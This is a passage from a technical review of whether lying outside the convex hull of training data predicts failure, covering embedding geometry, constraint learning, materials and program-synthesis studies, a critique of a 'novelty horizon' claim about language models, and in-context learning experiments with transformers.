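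In a comparison on PACS using the same architecture throughout, aligning only what the router selected avoided the loss of accuracy seen with other alignment, but didn't improve accuracy by itself. Accuracy was 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% when everything was aligned, 87.0% when a random selection was aligned, and 89.0% when only the router's selection was aligned. MESSI reached 90.9% only with extra penalties that made the router more decisive and spread the work evenly among the experts.

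### Curved representation spaces

Alignment acts only on the source domains, but fixing the shape of the embedding space also constrains unseen domains, because their embeddings must lie in the same space. Wang and colleagues, who treat domains as points in a Wasserstein space, argue that the curvature of the embedding space affects how well a model generalises. A sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R², so smaller spheres are more curved.

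They bound the expected gap between the risk on new domains and the training error on the sources. Besides the usual terms for the complexity of the model and the number of examples, the bound contains a term proportional to

1 / (I · √(K · m)),

where m is the number of source domains, K is a lower bound on the curvature, and I measures invariance. I is large when the embeddings of every possible domain have nearly the same distribution as the average domain's. Halving the radius of a sphere quadruples its curvature and so halves the term, which is as much as one would gain from four times as many source domains.

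Positive curvature keeps domains close together, because no two distributions on a small sphere can be far apart. Replacing one source domain with another therefore can't change the average risk by much, provided there is a limit on how fast the loss can change as an embedding moves. Without that limit, the classifier's weights could double whenever the radius halved, leaving its predictions unchanged.

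The bound also covers only targets that overlap with the average domain, because I is undefined when a target's embeddings lie where the average domain has none.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on PACS, OfficeHome and a set of digit collections. A single small sphere has little room for many classes, so they used several spheres of equal radius with centres that the network could move. Smaller spheres usually gave a smaller gap between target and source error. The exception on PACS was the photographs, where the gap was small at every radius.

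These results support the theory only in part. Because the measure is a gap, a network that fits the sources worse can appear to generalise better. The centres can also move apart, so the embeddings as a whole can cover a large region even when each sphere is tiny.

### Averages and straight lines in the architecture

Some parts of a network are confined to a convex hull by construction. In a transformer, the attention mechanism computes a score for each position in the input, turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights, and returns a weighted sum of vectors v₁, …, vₙ, known as values:

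output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output lies in the convex hull of the values. If the values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output is on the segment between them for any scores.

A transformer can still leave the hull of its training data. The network computes the values from the current input, so a new kind of input produces new values with a new hull. Later steps can move the result outside that hull too. The network adds the attention output to the vector already at that position, and if that vector is (2, 2), the sum lies far from the segment. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that every transformer block then ends in a feed-forward network, which keeps repeated averaging from making all the vectors alike.

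Many feed-forward networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function, which limits how it can extrapolate. Along any straight line through the input space, its output changes at a constant rate after the last bend.

Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on x² for x between −3 and 3. Near 3 the curve has a slope of about 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly as 6x − 9. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 51 instead of 100 at x = 10. Sigmoid units level off in both directions, so a sigmoid network's output flattens at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

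Networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, are harder to predict from their individual units. A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes to zero on the other, but a good fit to x² generally needs units that face both ways, so the network grows on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200, one such network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, while the correct value is 40,000.

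Continuing in a straight line beyond the training data is sometimes correct. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x, with the bend at zero inside the training range, extrapolates it almost perfectly at any distance. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth can't extrapolate to the other forty-seven, because the training data doesn't show where they bend.

If "generalises" just means having a small error, Rocha and colleagues go too far when they conclude from cases like these that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if it computes the same structure as the process that generated the data. Adcock and colleagues proved that error far from the data can approach zero for certain smooth functions, even though their networks only approximated those functions. A classifier can be correct even when the error is large. If its task is to decide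 whether x² exceeds 20, predicting 27 instead of 36 gives the same answer.

Linear extrapolation is also a poor model of how image networks behave. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Normalising the embeddings and restricting outputs to probabilities prevent the unlimited growth seen in the one-dimensional examples.

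### Limits on the inputs

Pixel brightness is bounded, say between 0 and 1, so every possible picture lies in a cube with one dimension per pixel. This limits how far one can extrapolate in pixel space. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 in a painting and 0.3 in a photograph, extrapolating with weights of 1.2 and −0.2 gives 1.02, which is above the maximum.

Restricting inputs to the cube has the same effect on the sample hull as restricting embeddings to unit length. A drawing in pure black and white is a corner of the cube, and a corner can't be an average of other points in the cube, so the drawing is outside the hull of any set of other pictures.

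A looser test than membership in the convex hull is whether each coordinate lies between its lowest and highest values in the training data. The points that pass form a box. For the training points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the point (3, 3) is inside the box but outside the hull. The box is nearly useless for ordinary photographs because it includes almost all possible images, since almost every pixel is black in some training picture and white in another.

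Limits on inputs are most useful when a computer chooses them. In constraint learning, an optimiser searches for the best decision, such as the cheapest food basket, and a trained model predicts whether each candidate is acceptable. The optimiser tends to find candidates that the model wrongly predicts are acceptable, often far from the training data. Engineers therefore restrict the search to a "validity domain", such as the convex hull of the training points.

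Maragno and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, tested this on a simplified planning problem of the World Food Programme. The optimiser chose amounts of 25 foods to make a cheap, nutritious basket with a palatability of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulator supplied 121,589 training baskets and the true palatability of each basket the optimiser chose. The table gives the mean squared error of six kinds of model on held-back baskets and on the optimiser's baskets.

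| Model | Held-back baskets | Chosen without the hull | Chosen inside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Support vector machine | 0.019 | 0.226 | 0.027 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

A mean squared error of 0.25 corresponds to a typical error of 0.5, so without the hull constraint most of these models were useless at the points the optimiser chose. Adding the constraint removed most of the error. This is consistent with the finding that image networks do well outside the sample hull. Test images fall outside it by chance and usually stay near the data, whereas an optimiser moves towards points where the model's errors make the objective look better.

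Maragno and colleagues also define an enlarged hull for cases where the plain hull excludes good solutions. It contains every point within a distance r of the plain hull, where the user chooses r. In the triangle above, the point (2.1, 2.1) is 0.14 from the nearest edge, so the enlarged hull includes it when r is 0.2. The paper's prose describes the region as balls around the training points, but its formula also includes points that are more than r from every training point. For example, if the only training points are (0, 0) and (4, 0) and r is 0.2, the enlarged hull includes (2, 0.2), which is more than 2 units from both.

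In a simpler version of the food problem, with a decision tree as the model, the optimiser found cheaper baskets as r grew from 0 to 0.8. Their true palatability stayed near the required 0.5 as long as r was below 0.25, so the model remained usable slightly outside the hull but not far outside it.

In *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, Zhu and Burer first tighten the hull and then enlarge it. To tighten it, they add the outcome as an extra coordinate, so that an input and its predicted outcome must be a weighted average of training inputs and their observed outcomes. Suppose the true function is (x − 1.75)², which is lowest at 1.75, and the model is a straight line fitted to four points between 1 and 3. Minimising the model's prediction over the plain hull gives x = 1, where the line predicts 0.09 and the true value is 0.56. Minimising it over the extended hull gives x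 of about 1.37, where the prediction is 0.28 and the true value is 0.14.

In 37,800 experiments on seven test functions with 2 to 10 inputs, the plain hull's median prediction error at the chosen solution ranged from 42% to 103% of the error with the box as the only limit, depending on the function and how the data were sampled. For the extended hull, the range was 6% to 102%. Enlarging the extended hull usually increased the error. On one function, it rose from 9% of the box's error to 44% with an enlargement radius of 5% of the search region's diameter, and to 86% with a radius of 10%. On a few others, a small enlargement reduced the error slightly.

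More accurate predictions can still lead to worse decisions. In a pricing problem with a known answer, replacing the box with the extended hull cut the prediction error to 16% of its previous value, but the resulting revenue was almost 11 times further from the true optimum. The hull had excluded the best prices along with those where predictions were unreliable.

Other methods query the real system near each proposed solution and adjust the region as the search proceeds. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) notes that these methods typically assume noise-free data, a differentiable model and direct access to the real system. A planner usually lacks such access when each query means delivering a month of food and asking people whether they liked it.

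## Whether lying outside the region predicts failure

An optimiser that leaves the hull tends to find inputs the model gets wrong, so these failures are weak evidence about new data that no optimiser selected. To test whether the boundary matters for such data, researchers have to define a region, compare the model's errors inside and outside it, and rule out other reasons why the cases outside might be harder. Zhang and colleagues ordered the targets in their rotation experiments by angle, but did not locate them relative to any hull. Other studies do measure a region, but they use dense patches, boxes and balls instead of the convex hull of the training data.

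### Materials with a missing element

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 tests on three databases, each containing between 76,000 and about a million materials. Each test removed one group of materials, such as all those containing magnesium or all those with a certain crystal symmetry, then trained a model on the rest and measured its accuracy on the missing group. The main task was to predict formation energy, the change in energy when a material forms from its elements. The models included tree ensembles, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, and a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals.

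Most of the tests were easy. When Li and colleagues removed one element at a time from the Materials Project database, ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tests. XGBoost, a much simpler tree method, reached that level on 68%. When they removed one symmetry group at a time, ALIGNN exceeded 0.95 on every test.

One reason is that most of these models represent elements by attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element often falls between elements in the training data. In a small dataset limited to the six metals from chromium to copper, XGBoost's R² ranged from 0.87 for copper, at the end of the row, to 0.93 for iron, near the middle. The language model treats each element's symbol as a separate token, with no built-in information about which elements are similar. It did worst on most of the missing-element tests, although it did well on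 ordinary test data.

Removing a symmetry group from the training data often changes the data very little, because near-copies of the removed crystals can remain. For example, slightly distorting a cubic crystal puts it in a different symmetry class.

To see which test materials were really unfamiliar, Li and colleagues compressed a model's representations of the materials to two dimensions with UMAP, then estimated the density of training data around each test material. They classed materials in dense areas as inside the training region and the others as outside.

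| Left out of training | Share of test materials inside | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | R² of at least 0.95 overall for ALIGNN |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% | Error lower than on ordinary test data |
| Magnesium | 76% | R² much lower outside than inside |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside, close to 0 outside |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 inside, poor overall |

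The comparisons within a single test are the best evidence here that the region matters. Every material in the oxygen test contains oxygen, yet the model predicted the well-covered ones accurately and the rest badly. But this region is a set of dense patches in a two-dimensional projection, so a sparse gap in the middle of the hull would count as outside. Such projections can also distort distances and hulls. Errors were smaller in denser areas only on average, with some large errors in dense areas and some small ones in sparse areas.

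An R² near zero doesn't mean the predictions are useless. If a model ranked every compound perfectly but overestimated each energy by one standard deviation, its R² would be 0. ALIGNN's errors were partly of this kind. It consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds, but its predictions still had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the true values. A simple linear correction can remove much of such a bias.

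Something other than distance may also cause the failures. Li and colleagues trained a second model to correct the first one's errors and examined which features it relied on. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the corrections depended mainly on chemical composition, not crystal structure. They concluded that the link between chemistry and energy is very different for these elements. In the risk bound for unseen domains, this would be a label mismatch, which can cause errors at any distance. An element with unusual chemistry will probably also lie far from the training data, so the tests can't separate the two causes.

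Whether materials lay inside the region also helped predict whether more data would reduce the error. For materials with five or more elements, ALIGNN's error fell steadily as the training set grew. When fluorine compounds were left out of training, its error on them rose as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 materials. When hydrogen compounds were left out of the largest database, going from 10,000 to a million training materials increased the error on them fivefold. A model trained on 1% of that data made errors centred near zero, while the model trained on all of it systematically overestimated.

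Longer training could do similar damage. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then kept rising, while its error on familiar materials continued to fall.

### Predicting accuracy from boxes in embedding space

An engineer who wants to use a network in a new place often has pictures from there but no labels, so can't measure the network's accuracy there. *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) estimates that accuracy from where the new pictures fall in the network's embedding space.

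They start with labelled test pictures from the original domain and fit a decision tree that predicts the network's successes and failures from the embeddings. The tree divides the space into cells, each defined by at most ten of the embedding's 1,664 or 4,096 coordinates. For each cell, they record the network's error rate and the range of the test pictures' values on each coordinate that defines the cell. These ranges form a box, which they call a convex hull, although a box is a looser test because it only checks each coordinate's range. Using so few coordinates keeps nearly everything from falling outside the region, as it would with a hull in high dimensions.

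A new picture that lands inside a box is assigned that box's error rate, and one outside every box is marked "unknown". Suppose 60% of the new pictures land in a box with 2% errors, 30% land in a box with 20% errors, and 10% land outside every box. The predicted error rate is 7.2% if the network is right about all the unknown pictures and 17.2% if it is wrong about all of them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with three networks on five new datasets, or 15 cases in total. The tasks were to recognise pedestrians, to recognise melanomas, and to tell animals from objects. For one network and pedestrian dataset, the method predicted 10% errors and 11% unknown outcomes, and the true error rate was 12%. The true rate fell between the optimistic and pessimistic predictions in nearly every case.

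The new method reportedly gave the best predictions in 13 of the 15 cases. However, the rival method needs extra information about the pictures, such as the weather or the patient's age, which the animal datasets lack. Both methods therefore ran in only nine cases, and the new one predicted better in seven of them.

The optimistic and pessimistic predictions also provide a rough test of whether being outside the boxes means failure. The optimistic predictions, which treat the pictures outside as correct, were closer to the true error rate in all six pedestrian cases, while the pessimistic ones, which treat them as errors, were closer in all six animal cases. The animal datasets had some of the largest shifts, with night scenes in one and pictures at a third of the original resolution in the other. These results suggest that leaving the box was mostly harmless for pedestrians and often a sign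 of error for animals, but they rely on overall error rates, not errors on the outside pictures alone.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to identify individual mistakes by rejecting pictures from cells where the network was usually wrong. In four of the six cases where the network's error rate was at least 15%, this worked better than accepting every prediction. But the procedure treats every prediction for a picture outside the boxes as correct, so the gain came entirely from differences among pictures inside them.

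The researchers doubt that a convex hull is always the right shape. They suggest that distance from the tested pictures might work better than a yes-or-no test. They also note that an adversarial picture, altered slightly to fool the network, might stay inside the region and still get the wrong label.

### Programs with unfamiliar behaviour or structure

With pictures and materials, it is hard to know everything a new domain might contain. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by listing all of the roughly 7 million valid programs in a tiny language for arithmetic. Each program turns one number into another with up to six operations, such as addition or a sine. The researchers trained small transformers to write a program from 1,000 examples of its inputs and outputs, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the same outputs as the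 original program on all 1,000.

Each program has two embeddings of 32 numbers. One describes the program's behaviour, using the shape of its graph, and the other describes the structure of its code. A program can therefore be unusual in one respect and ordinary in the other.

Their first experiment tests what they call density generalisation, in which the test data has the same support (the set of possible programs) as the training data but different frequencies. This is similar to changing the proportions inside a mixture hull. A model trained on a mix of programs with highly varied behaviour solved 30.5% of new programs from that mix in one attempt. It solved 9.9% of programs from a second mix, which was diverse in both behaviour and structure, while a model trained on the second mix solved 19.3%. Training on the wrong proportions therefore roughly halved performance, even though every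 test program was within the training support.

The second experiment tests support generalisation. Voigt and colleagues drew a ball around the centre of each embedding space, large enough to contain 80% of the programs. They trained only on programs inside the ball and tested on other programs inside and outside it.

| Embedding | Inside, one attempt | Outside, one attempt | Inside, ten attempts | Outside, ten attempts |
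|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% | 41.6% | 30.5% |

Unfamiliar behaviour did not reduce performance, while unfamiliar structure reduced the single-attempt score by about 30%. Because a ball is convex, it contains the hull of the training programs, so every program outside the ball is also outside the hull. The first row of the table is therefore a clear case in which lying outside the hull did not predict failure.

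The hull can't explain the second row either. Voigt and colleagues scale the structural embeddings to length 1, and a unit vector is never in the hull of other unit vectors. Test programs on both sides of the ball's boundary are therefore outside the hull, unless their embeddings exactly match those of training programs. Distance is a better candidate explanation. When the test programs came from a different mix than the training programs, those the models solved were closer on average to their nearest training example than those they failed on.

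Voigt and colleagues infer that the models work by a kind of fuzzy retrieval, interpolating between programs in their training data. But scores could also drop outside the region because programs with unusual structure are harder to write. The inside and outside scores come from different test programs, and the experiment doesn't include a model trained on the outer programs for comparison, which would show how much of the drop is due to difficulty.

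The structural gap widened as the researchers used more computing power. But their largest model had eight layers, and none of the models could work through intermediate steps before answering, as current coding systems do.

### The shape of the embeddings as a rival predictor

Some warning signs of failure can be measured without data from the target domain. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look only at how a network arranges the classes it was trained on. They treat each class as the convex hull of its embeddings and use the hulls to measure how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes, not to test whether new inputs fall inside.

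Their theory concerns N, the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes remain separable at least half the time after a random projection. For P classes,

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

D is the effective dimension, roughly how many of the directions in which a class varies matter for classification. R is the spread of a class relative to its distance from the centre. Ψ is the utility, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if the network has compressed its classes inefficiently. For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11.

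A smaller D makes the known classes easier to separate. But when Chou and colleagues trained many networks to similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, froze their encoders and trained a new final layer on other classes, the networks with low D and Ψ usually did worse. The researchers think these networks had specialised too much, relying on a few features that were enough for the original classes.

A further test used 20 network designs from a public library, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. For 14 designs, D and Ψ gave the same prediction about which set should transfer better, and that prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) across nine new datasets.

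Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. That is 67 of 180 comparisons, so it appears to cover all 20 designs. On the 126 comparisons where the geometric markers yielded a prediction, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only about a third of the time. But the markers favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons. The markers were therefore right in only seven more comparisons than this simple rule, although they also yielded no prediction for six designs where neither set of weights was clearly better.

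These markers predict success on datasets with new classes, where the network gets labelled examples to train its final layer. Domain generalisation requires a different kind of success. When Chou and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted images of the original classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor and the geometric pattern did not hold.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) measures the similarity of two inputs by how small changes to the network's weights would affect its output on each. Images that are far apart in pixel space may be close by this measure. In simple experiments, the paper links failures of extrapolation to a gap in the rank of the space this measure defines, which suggests that the test inputs lie partly along directions missing from the training data. This is closer to testing whether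 inputs lie in the span of the training data than whether they lie in its convex hull.

### The claim that language models fail beyond a "novelty horizon"

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make a much stronger claim about large language models. They define a task as beyond a model's novelty horizon if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- the required output lies outside the convex hull of the training data in some suitable vector space;
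- the task requires causal reasoning that the statistical patterns in the training data don't capture;
- the task concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the training data ended.

They predict that performance declines gradually as a task approaches the horizon and collapses beyond it. On their account, neither a larger model nor a better prompt can prevent this. Crossing the horizon would take a different kind of system, such as a language model connected to a physics simulator.

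The first condition is hard to apply because the definition doesn't specify which vector space to use. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every new picture lies outside the hull, and the same is probably true of new texts, including those that models write well.

To test the theory, Kimuya and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to simulate measurements of a short circuit in a small electronic device. They compared the results with real data from an earlier experiment, in which a network of three diodes limited the voltage. The first prompt gave only the supply voltages and currents and the type of sensor, and the second added the full experimental procedure. Both times, the model wrote a program that generated the simulated readings. The table gives the average readings with a 2.5-volt supply.

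| Data | Voltage | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Real measurements | 0.913 V | 8.46 A |
| Program from the short prompt | 2.50 V | 50.0 A |
| Program from the full procedure | 0.054 V | 4.89 A |

The short prompt leaves out the diodes, so a human engineer couldn't have worked out the right voltage from it either. The second result is a more meaningful failure because the model had the procedure and still produced a voltage 17 times too low. Its current readings also had extreme outliers that the real ones lacked. The noise from the short prompt was unrealistic too, with a correlation of 0.05 between successive voltage readings, compared with 0.47 in the real data.

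The result that Kimuya and colleagues call the most striking is much weaker. They subtracted voltage divided by current from the recorded resistance. The difference was typically about 0.006 ohms in the real data but practically zero in the generated data, which they take as proof that the model didn't produce voltage and current as independent noisy measurements. But their appendix describes a program that adds separate noise to voltage and current, then calculates resistance by dividing one by the other. When resistance is calculated this way, the difference is always zero, apart from rounding, whether the voltage and current are real or invented.

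The benchmark has problems as well. Kimuya and colleagues judge the data partly by how well it fits their own formula for the circuit. On the real measurements, the formula has an R² of −0.063 at one supply voltage and −0.027 at the other, so it predicts slightly worse than always guessing the average voltage. They also report an overall fidelity score of zero for the full procedure's data, but elsewhere in the paper the score is undefined because one of its components could not be calculated.

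The experiment also can't show a collapse at the edge of the hull, because Kimuya and colleagues never compute a hull. They argue that the task meets all three conditions, so even a clear failure wouldn't show which one was responsible. They do place low voltages, where the familiar Ohm's law applies, inside the horizon and higher ones outside it. All the data from the full procedure fell in the low range, where the theory predicts adequate performance, but the data were wrong, with voltage tending to fall as current rose.

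The experiment used one model, two prompts and two supply voltages, which gave four generated datasets to compare with two real ones. In a parallel test, the model wrote out the numbers directly and again produced unrealistic data. Kimuya and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each prompt, so readers can't tell how much the results vary by chance. This is too little evidence to support a conclusion about all language models, whatever their size.

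### New mathematical results from language models

Mathematics is another test of whether language models can help produce anything new. Voigt and colleagues mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems developed by Google DeepMind that combine a language model with evolutionary search. The model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become starting points for the next round.

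In 2023, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. A cap set is a set of points in a grid, with three possible values per coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

These results count against the broad version of the claim. Kimuya and colleagues write that "Novelty is limited to interpolation within the convex hull of the training corpus" and conclude that human scientists remain the only authors of discovery. A cap set larger than any found before is new by any ordinary standard. Read literally, their third condition also puts it beyond the horizon, since nobody had found it when the training data ended.

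Kimuya and colleagues could reply that the winning programs combine familiar pieces of code and so lie inside the hull. That would preserve the geometric claim, but the hull would then contain results that mathematicians had missed, and a system could make discoveries without leaving it. A better reply is that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are more than pure language models, since the evaluator and the search determine which programs are kept. Kimuya and colleagues do allow hybrid systems to cross the horizon, but their examples are causal models and simulators, and in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve a language model still wrote the programs.

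Mathematics also differs from measurement in that a computer can check a cap set without observing anything, while the resistance of a particular wire can't be determined by reasoning alone. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that a model can invent accurate sensor readings for a circuit it has no access to. Kimuya and colleagues may well be right on that narrower point.

The geometric claim remains untested because neither result included a measured hull. To test it, a researcher would have to choose an embedding in advance and compute it for both the programs in the training data and the new ones. Finding the new programs outside the hull would reveal little, since most failed attempts would probably be outside it too. Comparing how far successful and failed attempts lie from the hull, on problems of similar difficulty, would be more informative.

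## A controlled test with transformers that learn tasks from prompts

Nobody can compute the convex hull of a language model's entire training data, but researchers who train small transformers on artificial tasks can choose the training region and know exactly where it ends.

These experiments use in-context learning, a trained transformer's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The prompt lists inputs x₁, x₂, … with their labels y₁, y₂, …, and each label is the dot product of its input with a hidden vector w. This vector is the task, and it changes from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with a new input, and the model must predict its label. If the input (1, 0) has the label 3 and (0, 1) has the label −1, then w is (3, −1), and the label of (2, 2) is 4.

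Without noise, ten independent examples determine a ten-dimensional task exactly. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, then finds w wherever it lies. A long prompt therefore contains enough information to solve even an unfamiliar task, so if a transformer fails, the reason is what it learned in training.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced this test with 20-dimensional tasks. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, while least squares reached zero after 20. Even the best of the 32 million training tasks would have given an error of about 0.2 on a new task, so the model wasn't just looking up a stored answer. But the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so these results don't show whether the model generalises beyond it.

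### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, restricted the training tasks to part of the space. Each task was a ten-dimensional vector of length 1, chosen at random from those within an angle φ of a fixed direction v. These vectors form a cap that covers half the unit sphere at φ = 90° and all of it at 180°.

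They trained 12 transformers built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, one for each half-angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 50 examples per prompt. Below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well on the whole sphere, even on tasks almost opposite v. When the labels contained noise with a variance of 0.25, this change happened at about 135°.

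The convex hull of a cap is the solid ball with a slice cut off. For a 120° cap, it contains every point of the ball whose component along v is at least −0.5. Every unit vector outside the cap has a component below −0.5, so it is also outside the hull. The same holds at any angle, because no unit vector is an average of other unit vectors. The models trained on wide caps therefore succeeded outside the convex hull of all their possible training tasks.

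In ten dimensions, only a small part of the sphere was missing from training, since a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere and a 135° cap covers more than 99%. Coverage doesn't explain the threshold, because Goddard and colleagues also found the change near 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere.

They also tested tasks that pointed in the same directions as the training tasks but were shorter than 1. Models trained on caps of about 45° or more performed well on these. The hull of a 45° cap contains only points with a component of at least 0.71 along v, so every task of length 0.5 is outside it. For caps of 90° or more, the shorter tasks are inside the hull. Transformers don't always generalise to changes of this sort. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), a 12-layer transformer was brittle when the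 distribution of target values changed, but gradient descent on the same problems was not.

Goddard and colleagues describe their experiment as domain generalisation under covariate shift, with the whole prompt as the input. Without noise, a long prompt contains enough information to determine whether its task is in the cap, so a flexible enough classifier could separate the training prompts from the others perfectly. The H-divergence would then reach its maximum of 2, and the risk bound would be too loose to be useful, even for models that succeed.

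### A predictor that can't leave the hull

The convex hull is a real limit for one predictor, the Bayes-optimal one for the training tasks. It starts from the knowledge that w is in the cap, weights each possible task by how well it fits the prompt, and takes the weighted average, so its estimate always lies in the convex hull of the cap. (Goddard and colleagues write that it lies in the cap itself, but averaging shortens it.)

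For a 120° cap and the task −v, the nearest point in the hull is −0.5v. With the experiment's standard Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error equals the squared distance between the estimate and the true task. Any estimate in the hull therefore has an error of at least 0.25, however long the prompt is. If the prompt identifies the best-fitting task in the cap, the error is about 1, because the nearest tasks in the cap are at distance 1 from −v.

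The transformers could beat the Bayes-optimal predictor on distant tasks only because they had not learned its rule. Even models trained on caps of 45° to 120° did so on tasks about 175° from v, though their errors there were still much larger than on tasks inside the cap.

Training on long prompts without noise does little to favour one rule over the other, since both identify every training task exactly. With fewer than ten examples, using information about the cap improves predictions. Inside their caps, the specialised models beat least squares on short prompts, while the models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares throughout. With noise, information about the cap improves predictions on longer prompts too, which may be why noise raises the threshold.

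### The number of tasks and the width of the cap

In the main experiment, every training prompt had a new task. Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models on fixed lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks, with four models for each combination of list length and angle. They counted a model as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error, and found three regimes.

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks far outside the cap |
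|---|---|---|
| Few | Failure | Failure |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Success | Failure |
| Many, from a wide cap | Success | Success |

When trained on few tasks, the models fitted those tasks but couldn't learn new ones from a prompt. Whether they succeeded far outside the cap depended on both the number of tasks and the cap's angle. A wide cap with few tasks was not enough, perhaps because the tasks were then too sparse.

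The threshold stayed near 120° with two, three or ten layers, but it changed with the type of task. It was about 135° in a classification version. When each task was a small neural network with 12 weights, the threshold was about 60° if all the weights came from one sphere and about 135° if each layer's weights came from a separate sphere.

### A theorem about the span

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for a simpler transformer with one layer and linear attention, which omits the exponential that ordinary attention uses to turn scores into weights.

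Kwon and colleagues draw their training tasks from several Gaussian distributions, all centred at zero and each confined to a flat subspace. In three dimensions, for example, half the tasks might lie on the first axis and half on the second. The task (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies between the two axes, where the training distribution has zero density. They prove that as prompts get longer, the expected squared error on such tasks falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest possible value. The result holds at every angle between the training subspaces, and they extend it to combinations of more than two subspaces.

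The model makes its prediction in three steps:

- It averages yᵢxᵢ over the examples, which gives an estimate of w.
- It multiplies the estimate by a matrix A learned in training. In the limit, A keeps the part of the estimate in the span of the training tasks and removes the rest.
- It takes the dot product of the result with the new input.

The second step leaves the task (0.6, 0.8, 0) unchanged but changes the task (0.8, 0, 0.6) to (0.8, 0, 0), which gives a squared error of 0.36.

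If the test tasks fill a subspace of q dimensions tilted by an angle θ away from the training span, the error is

q sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With q = 10 and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30° and 10 at 90°. The second figure is what a model would get by always predicting zero.

Gaps between the training subspaces don't matter because A depends only on the covariance of the tasks, which measures how much they vary in each direction. Tasks that lie only on two axes can have the same covariance as tasks that fill the plane in a round cloud, and the model would learn the same A from either.

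The theorem describes a limiting case. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), by the same group, gives a bound for finite prompts. For two five-dimensional subspaces without noise, the error stays below 0.1 when training and test prompts each contain 540 examples, compared with an error of 5 from always predicting zero.

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer GPT-2 model trained on two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. With long prompts, its error was close to zero throughout the span of the two subspaces and approached the predicted value outside it. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025), Hill, Eyre and Creager restricted either the inputs or the tasks to ten of 20 dimensions in training. Their transformers then failed on the full space, where least squares would succeed.

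The result also extended to some nonlinear functions. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on multiples of three cosine waves, with only one wave in each prompt. The model learned weighted sums of the three, which it had never seen in training. A model trained on only one of the waves did worse the more the other two contributed to the sum. Tests with Hermite polynomials, another standard set of functions, gave similar results.

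### Neither the hull nor the span predicts the threshold

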